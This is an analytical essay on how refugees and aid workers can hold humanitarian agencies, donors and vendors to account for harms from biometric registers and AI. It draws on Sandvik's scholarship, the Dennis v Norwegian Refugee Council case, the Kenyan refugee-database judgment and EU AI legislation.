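
Refugee lawyers traditionally work on legal aid, law reform and formal procedures such as refugee status determination. If an official refuses a claim and gives reasons, the lawyer can challenge them. Sandvik (2021), in *Digital Refugee Lawyering*, argues that lawyers must now also identify the protection problems that digital systems create and how these relate to legal claims. She considers risks to humanitarian space, to the infrastructure through which agencies manage refugees, and to legal work itself. Respective examples would be an armed group demanding aid data, an error spreading between linked registers, and a hacked exchange between lawyer and client.

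Sandvik also raises the possibility that technology leaves law "displaced". This can happen even while the right of appeal still exists. For example, a database field changes from "active" to "inactive", a scanner at the food counter shows the result, and a clerk acts on it. There may be no letter to appeal against and no official who remembers deciding anything. Knowledge of the 1951 Refugee Convention will be of little help to the lawyer, who needs to know who can edit the record, how the software decides that two fingerprints match, and which other databases have copied the error.

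A refugee lawyer's duties also become harder to reconcile. Sandvik argues that refugee lawyers are accountable to rule-of-law standards and international protection as well as to individual clients. A client who needs food this week may prefer that the lawyer quietly call the camp office, even if a formal complaint would expose a fault affecting hundreds of others.

### Following one complaint

Suppose a UN agency's register wrongly marks a refugee as inactive, an error that UN agencies recorded in Kenya. She scans her finger at the monthly distribution, the screen shows no entitlement, and she goes home without food.

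Her best chance is the agency's help desk. A clerk who can edit the register may compare her old ration card with the record and reactivate her the same day. If the clerk trusts the record instead, she can ask for a supervisor and perhaps an internal review, but nobody outside the agency can overrule its decision. If she uses the complaints system, she may not be heard at all. Fast reports the media scholar Mirca Madianou's finding that digital feedback channels tend to satisfy donors' audits while silencing people whom a distribution has left out. In the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan, people missing from aid lists instead made themselves heard by bombarding community leaders with text messages.

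The register contains a false statement about her, and the GDPR includes a right to correction, but the agency's immunity prevents European data protection authorities from enforcing that right against it. The host country's authority, if there is one, faces the same obstacle. If a Danish NGO were in charge of the register, her complaint could proceed. However, the NGO would normally have a month to answer her request, and she could miss another distribution in that time. She would also need to know that a regulator in Copenhagen might help her. According to the essay on the ICRC's blog, it is doubtful that aid recipients are in a position to take part in formal enforcement at all.

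If the recipient sued the UN agency, the host state's courts would have to dismiss her claim unless the UN waived its immunity. The 1946 convention requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private-law disputes, but in practice the UN decides whether a claim qualifies. She could sue the host state instead, since agencies say that the state is responsible for her right to food. The state would answer that it neither ran the register nor switched off her record. She could also sue an NGO without immunity, but she would have to find a lawyer and a legal duty that the NGO had broken. No binding treaty gives her a general right to humanitarian assistance.

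The donor has more influence over the agency than any judge in the country, because it can demand an audit or withhold the next payment. But a harmed recipient has no rights under the funding agreement, which is between the donor and the agency. Cutting funds over her case could also leave other people without food. Donors have not led on the newer systems either. *AI in Aid* (Sandvik and Jumbert, 2023) found that no major donor country engaged extensively with AI in its humanitarian policy.

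The vendor is a private company that usually has no immunity of its own, but it too has a contract only with the agency. It can say that its software only reported a failed match and that the agency chose to stop the ration, and the recipient cannot easily check this without the system logs. EU law requires European companies that process data for others to keep it secure, among other duties, but these companies do not decide who receives food. Access Now's *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (2026) points to a lack of adequate legal frameworks and safeguards for the sector's use of such technology.

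Vendors may see the agency's position as an advantage. UNHCR began testing IrisGuard's iris scanners in Jordan in 2013. The company's founder said that refugees become "citizens of a country called UNHCR" and asked whether that country did not have the right to own their data. Twigt points out that UNHCR is not a state, and that registering with it does not guarantee legal recognition or access to rights.

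Replacing the UN agency with the Danish NGO therefore solves the immunity problem but not the problem of time. Data protection law also helps her mainly because the record is wrong. If the agency had stopped her ration by applying a harsh poverty formula to accurate data, she would have no error to correct and would have to challenge the formula itself.

### The case for soft law and immunity

Aid workers have reasons to prefer guidance to legislation. After an earthquake, a strict rule requiring staff to complete a privacy assessment before registering anyone could delay food for thousands of people. Guidance lets them hand out food first and tidy the records later. Organisations can also revise guidance without waiting for a parliament, and they adapted existing frameworks when COVID-19 brought a rush of surveillance tools. Cost is another reason, as Sandvik reports that spending scarce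 aid money on highly paid lawyers looks bad within the sector.

Sandvik and Lidén accept part of this case. They describe lawmaking as always behind technology, and doubt that generic legislation can easily balance the risks and benefits of AI in a crisis. They also warn that regulation does not immediately guarantee accountability in a country at war. But Kreutzer and colleagues observe that guidance also goes out of date quickly. The argument from speed also weakens the longer an emergency lasts. Kakuma and Dadaab have existed since the early 1990s, and an agency that has registered people in the same camp for decades has had time to set up a way to appeal.

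Organisations are also trying to make soft law stricter. CDAC Network's *Governance, procurement and the frontline* describes work with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory on a foundation for AI "assurance", meaning structured checks on whether a system meets agreed standards. The foundation's developers consulted more than 50 practitioners and community members, and present it as more than an ethics checklist. Such checks could catch a faulty register before it causes people to be turned away, but anyone already turned away would still need someone to hear their case.

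The case for immunity is stronger, because it can protect recipients from governments. The 1946 convention makes the UN's archives inviolable, so a host state cannot lawfully seize a UN agency's refugee register or have its courts order the agency to hand it over. A local NGO with the same list has no such protection. For someone hiding from the host government or its allies, immunity may matter more than the chance to sue over a ration.

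Yet immunity did not keep the Rohingya's data from Myanmar. Without excusing the sharing, Fast explains how it could happen. Agencies need a government's permission to work in its country, which often comes with conditions such as sharing data. Immunity lets an agency refuse such conditions but does not require it to, and it prevents refugees from challenging a decision to agree. Governments are not always the threat, though, as in Ukraine, where the government and civil society groups refused to allow biometric registration during the war.

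The UN could also let recipients challenge its decisions while keeping its archives closed to states. For instance, an independent panel could inspect a disputed record on the agency's premises and order staff to restore a ration, without giving the host government a copy of the register.

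## Can courts, liability and new legislation hold aid organisations to account?

On 29 June 2012 gunmen attacked a convoy of the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), a large NGO based in Oslo, in the Dadaab camps in Kenya. They killed a driver, Abdi Ali, and took four employees across the border into Somalia. One was Steve Dennis, a Canadian who had been shot in the thigh. Kenyan authorities and a militia paid by the NRC freed the hostages after four days. Dennis later sued the NRC, and Sandvik has since used his case as her main example of litigation changing the aid sector.

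### Dennis v Norwegian Refugee Council

The central issue in the case was the duty of care, an organisation's legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect people from foreseeable harm. Sandvik (2019) writes in *Humanitarians in court* that aid organisations had mostly treated this duty as a matter of good personnel management. Earlier lawsuits had not produced a judgment on the duty of care. A Maryland court ruled that it lacked jurisdiction and dismissed one over the killing of an aid contractor in Pakistan. The charity Samaritan's Purse, sued by an employee whom rebels had abducted in Darfur, settled without admitting liability.

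Both sides agreed that the NRC owed Dennis compensation, but they disagreed about how much and about whether the NRC had been grossly negligent, which under Norwegian law means a clear deviation from responsible conduct. Dennis needed that finding to recover money for pain and suffering, and he also wanted the NRC to admit it publicly. Sandvik watched the trial in October 2015. As it was ending, the NRC conceded that it had been negligent with information about its Secretary General's visit, which the convoy was for.

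The Oslo District Court went further and found gross negligence. Hoppe and Williamson (2016) summarise its reasons in *Dennis vs Norwegian Refugee Council*. The risk of kidnapping was already high, and the visit raised it. Managers decided not to use armed escorts, against the advice of the NRC's own security managers. They could have cancelled the visit, kept it quieter or chosen another camp. They also expected the first car to reveal any roadside bomb to the cars behind, but did not tell Dennis and the others riding in the first car. The NRC had argued that a camp in Kenya could not be compared with the settings Norwegian courts normally deal with, but the court saw no basis for "a milder due care standard" for aid employers.

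The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) put the award at 4.4 million kroner. Sandvik and Hoppe both give a total of about 5.5 million, then worth roughly $650,000. The difference is probably legal costs, which News in English reported the NRC had to pay on top of the award.

In her 2024 essay on juridification, Sandvik concedes that a district court verdict has limited value as a precedent, but says that this one changed "standards, expectations, and practice across the sector". She does not show how many organisations rewrote their rules, or whether staff became safer. Commentators quickly treated the verdict as relevant in other countries, though lawyers disagreed about its force there. Hoppe points out that the court judged one visit, not the NRC's security management in general.

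The other victims did less well. Glenn Costes, a Filipino project manager kidnapped with Dennis, settled in 2017 for an undisclosed sum that Sandvik describes as allegedly modest. A Norwegian television documentary alleged that the NRC had pressed Abdi Ali's illiterate mother to accept a small lump sum and give up her right to sue.

### What a recipient would lack

If the NRC had instead run a ration database in Dadaab and wrongly cut off a refugee's rations, the immunity that protects UN agencies would not block her claim. The Norwegian rule on employers' liability that Dennis used also covers negligence towards outsiders, so she could in principle sue in an Oslo court.

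Dennis had an employment contract, and nobody doubted that an employer must protect its staff. The refugee would first have to persuade a judge that the NRC owed her a comparable duty over her data, and the judge might apply Kenyan law because the harm happened there. She would then have to show an injury. Both parties accepted that Dennis had been injured, but a month without rations may leave no medical record, and the likely damages could be less than the cost of an interpreter.

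Evidence would be even harder to get. Dennis could compare the managers' decisions with the NRC's own security procedures. He had internal evaluations that the organisation had tried to keep from circulating, and former colleagues testified for him. But a refugee usually doesn't know which setting made the software reject her fingerprint, let alone who chose it.

Dennis was also unusually well connected. He found his lawyer through the lawyer's sister, a prominent aid worker. The law firm did part of the work for free, and crowdfunding paid for some of the rest. Even so, the lawyer complained that witnesses had become impossible to reach shortly before the trial.

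### Kenyans in the refugee database

The closest case brought by people harmed by an aid database also comes from the area around Dadaab. UNHCR registered refugees there on behalf of the Kenyan government from 1991 until mid-2014. During droughts, Kenyan Somali families living near the camps registered too, because they needed the food. Human Rights Watch (2025) says about 40,000 Kenyans were affected, many of them children at the time. One man recalled that his parents took him to a camp when he was eight, after their 50 cows died.

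The harm came years later. Kenyans must apply for a national identity card at 18, and officials compare each applicant's fingerprints with the refugee register. If they found a match, they refused the card. Without it, a person could not open a bank account, buy a SIM card or work legally. One man completed an information technology course but never formally graduated, because he needed the card to rent the gown.

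The fingerprint matches were correct, but it was wrong to conclude from them that anyone who had once registered for refugee rations must be a foreigner. In 2017 Sandvik and her co-authors had warned about the linking of aid and state records at Dadaab, but they did not identify anyone it had hurt. In this case it had hurt thousands of people, though they were Kenyan citizens and not the refugees the article was about.

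Haki na Sheria, a Kenyan rights group, and three of those affected sued the government and UNHCR in 2021. In *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), the High Court of Kenya ruled largely in their favour. The government argued that the families had caused their own misfortune by lying. Judge John Onyiego accepted that they had lied, but held that they did so to survive and could not lose their citizenship for it. He gave the authorities 60 days to remove from refugee records everyone whom vetting committees had already cleared, more than 19,000 people by the claimants' count. He ordered vetting of those still waiting to begin within six months, but declined to declare them citizens himself.

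The claim closest to Sandvik's concerns failed. The claimants argued that UNHCR had collected sensitive data without informed consent and handed it to the government without telling them or assessing the risk. Although UNHCR took no part in the proceedings, the judge rejected the claim because the claimants had not proved a specific constitutional breach precisely enough. He described UNHCR and the government's refugee department as "like twin brothers or sisters" who share information. He had also struck out an expert report from the campaign group Privacy International, which the claimants had submitted without the court's permission.

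It is also unclear whether the harm came from UNHCR's copy of the data or the government's. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that Kenya's registration bureau had taken fingerprints in parallel, but 15 of the 16 people interviewed remembered only UNHCR staff registering them. UNHCR gave the government access to its own system in 2016. Human Rights Watch found that people had no procedure for having their records removed.

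The judgment has helped some people. A 34-year-old man who had finally received his card said he would now go to university. But Global Issues' *Stateless at Home* (2026) reported that Kenyan Somalis were still struggling to reclaim their citizenship in April 2026, long after the 60 days had run out. The claimants did not ask for damages. Their case also rested on a constitutional right to citizenship, which a Somali refugee with a false entry in the same database would not have.

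### More law, but for whom?

Sandvik would count both lawsuits as signs of juridification, the process by which law comes to regulate more activities and settle more conflicts, with more lawyers involved. She adds that aid workers and people in crisis increasingly see themselves as having legal claims. She made the argument after a January 2024 meeting in Luxembourg on cybersecurity and data protection, where one aid worker exclaimed, "We have a toxic relationship with the law". Another participant praised lawsuits as a way to get redress for digital harm, but the others responded coolly.

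Sandvik's evidence falls into three groups: technology regulation such as the GDPR, the Dennis case, and other legal activity. The third group includes discussion of humanitarian arbitration, disputes over the Red Cross emblem, and an ICRC patent on a prosthetic foot. These examples show that lawyers are doing more work in the sector, but a patent or trademark protects its owner and gives aid recipients no rights to enforce.

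Sandvik calls the resulting body of rules the "law of humanitarian action". It combines human rights law, humanitarian law, refugee law and disaster response law with soft law and technical rules. The label is useful for researchers because a single ration database can fall under several of these at once. The body of rules does not yet have its own court or an agreed order of priority among its parts, and Sandvik calls it "unwieldy".

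Law can also hinder aid. Sandvik and Dijkzeul (2019), in *New Directions in Humanitarian Governance*, describe governments prosecuting volunteers who sheltered or rescued migrants. In the United States, Norwegian People's Aid reached a costly settlement under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, after a private individual complained. All of this is juridification too, and much of it makes aid organisations answer to states. More laws and lawsuits therefore don't necessarily mean that downward accountability has improved.

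### Can anyone regulate generative AI in an emergency?

In their 2023 essay on generative AI (software that produces text, images or code), Sandvik and Lidén doubt that new legislation can keep pace with the technology or suit a crisis. They also consider whether existing international law could make its use in aid accountable. They reject humanitarian law because it mainly governs fighting and covers little of everyday aid work. They are more open to human rights, provided that organisations also rethink how they innovate and let the people affected take part.

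A later paper from Harvard Law School finds more use for humanitarian law, but for a different purpose. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, address governments, which have duties under that law to let relief through and not to discriminate in providing it. They suggest that officials work through five questions before relying on an AI tool:

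1. Which legal obligations and humanitarian aims are involved?
2. What judgements do those obligations require someone to make?
3. What part would the AI play in making them?
4. Would it help or harm the humanitarian purpose?
5. Could a legally responsible person still understand the output, challenge it and take responsibility for the decision?

One of their examples is a facial recognition app at an aid site, which labels each person a match, a non-match or uncertain. The officials must find out whether a non-match leads to a second look or in practice determines who goes without food. This is a better test than a general promise of human oversight, because an official who never overrules the app isn't deciding anything. It does not contradict Sandvik and Lidén, however, because the questions are for a government's lawyers and give a woman who is turned away after a non-match no procedure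 for challenging it.

Sandvik and Lidén want to move from accountability for governing experimental technologies to accountability for "experimental humanitarian governance". Suppose an agency uses one language model to summarise surveys of need, another to draft appeals to donors and a third to sort complaints. Each might pass its own safety check, but together they could still change whose hunger managers hear about and which complaints reach a person, without anyone having decided to run aid that way. Sandvik and Lidén think humanitarians should answer for that combined effect.

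The idea identifies a real gap in checks that examine one product at a time, but it is difficult to turn into law. A court needs a defendant, a breach and a harm, and none of these is clear when a whole sector changes gradually. The essay calls for humanitarians to "own" the problem but does not say who could make them do so.

### What the EU has done since 2023

The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when Sandvik and Lidén wrote. They thought it might require a minimum of accountability from anyone using risky systems, and might set a precedent elsewhere. The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models, as The Next Web reported that month. The duties for "high-risk" systems matter more for aid. They were also due in August 2026,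 but the EU moved to postpone them, to December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and decisions on public benefits.

The Act applies to organisations established in the EU that use AI, so a Danish NGO probably could not avoid it by running a system in Kenya. But its list of high-risk systems is poorly suited to refugee camps. The list covers systems that decide who gets public benefits when a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses them, so an NGO's ration list may not qualify. It also leaves out biometric checks that only confirm that a person is who she claims to be, which is what scanners at food counters usually do. The Act lets people complain to a national authority but gives them no right to compensation.

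The proposed AI liability directive would have made it easier to sue by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The EU has passed a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that enter the EU market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove a defect, a court can presume one. This would make it easier for someone suing a vendor to prove their case. But the directive compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a missed ration would not count unless it made someone ill. The directive probably would not cover a scanner sold only for use in a Kenyan camp.

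### Proposals and predictions

Sandvik's most concrete legal proposals predate these developments. In their 2017 article, Sandvik, Lindskov Jacobsen and McDonald call for a legal impact analysis of any experimental project, covering what happens if it succeeds as well as if it fails. The Kenyan database shows why both matter. Such an analysis would have considered who might lose food because of a bad match, and what the state would do, ten years later, with a correct match to a child whose parents had needed food.

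They also want to require evidence about harm in any publicly funded project. They place the burden of proof on aid organisations before deployment, not in a lawsuit. But a similar rule in court might have changed the outcome for UNHCR in Garissa, where the claimants lost on data sharing because they could not prove their case. If UNHCR had been required to show that it had assessed the risks of the handover, a lack of evidence would have counted against it.

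The article also calls for investment in local dispute resolution and for mechanisms that give affected people "a meaningful ability to hold implementers to account". It does not say who would sit on a local panel, who would pay for it or whether it could order an agency to restore a ration. A panel without that power would resemble the complaints desks that agencies already run. The 2023 essay adds that governing experimental technology requires suitable laws, oversight and training, but does not draft any laws either.

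Sandvik expects that organisations will have to spend more on lawyers, and that they will have to defend their brands more vigorously as the sector grows outside the Global North. In 2019 she thought that the Dennis verdict could become a precedent over time. According to her archived PRIO page, her next book will be about humanitarian regulation, which would be the natural place for a fuller legal design. The book does not appear to have come out by December 2026.

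### Would litigation take money from aid?

The NRC argued against liability at the trial, warning of "enormous ripple effects for the aid industry" and saying that important work might stop. A charity that pays damages has less to spend on food, and one that fears a lawsuit may withdraw from the places where people need it most. Sandvik and Dijkzeul welcome a legal duty of care but share some of these concerns, saying that such a duty can lead to risk avoidance and more bureaucracy.

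On cost, Sandvik replies that humanitarians may have to accept the expense of legal advice, as they are having to do with the growing cost of cybersecurity. She also finds it odd that a sector short of funds rarely discusses its losses from poor procurement, which better lawyers might reduce. In the Dennis case, she asks whether the NRC's resistance to law had made it more vulnerable to expensive litigation. Aid workers she spoke to thought the NRC should have settled.

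Christine Williamson, a staff care specialist whom Hoppe interviewed, gives the best answer on risk. The NRC lost because it departed from its own security measures and left its staff unable to decide whether to accept the extra danger, not because it worked in a dangerous camp. An organisation that follows sensible procedures can keep working in such places. The NRC still had around 6,000 employees in 31 countries in 2018, although that does not show whether smaller organisations pulled out of anywhere.

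The incentives created by data liability would depend on which harms the law covered. An agency afraid of being sued over a leak might stop collecting fingerprints it does not need, which would make recipients safer. But if it feared lawsuits for wrongly excluding people from aid, it might keep more records to defend its decisions, and those records could leak. A law that covered only one of these harms could therefore make the other worse.
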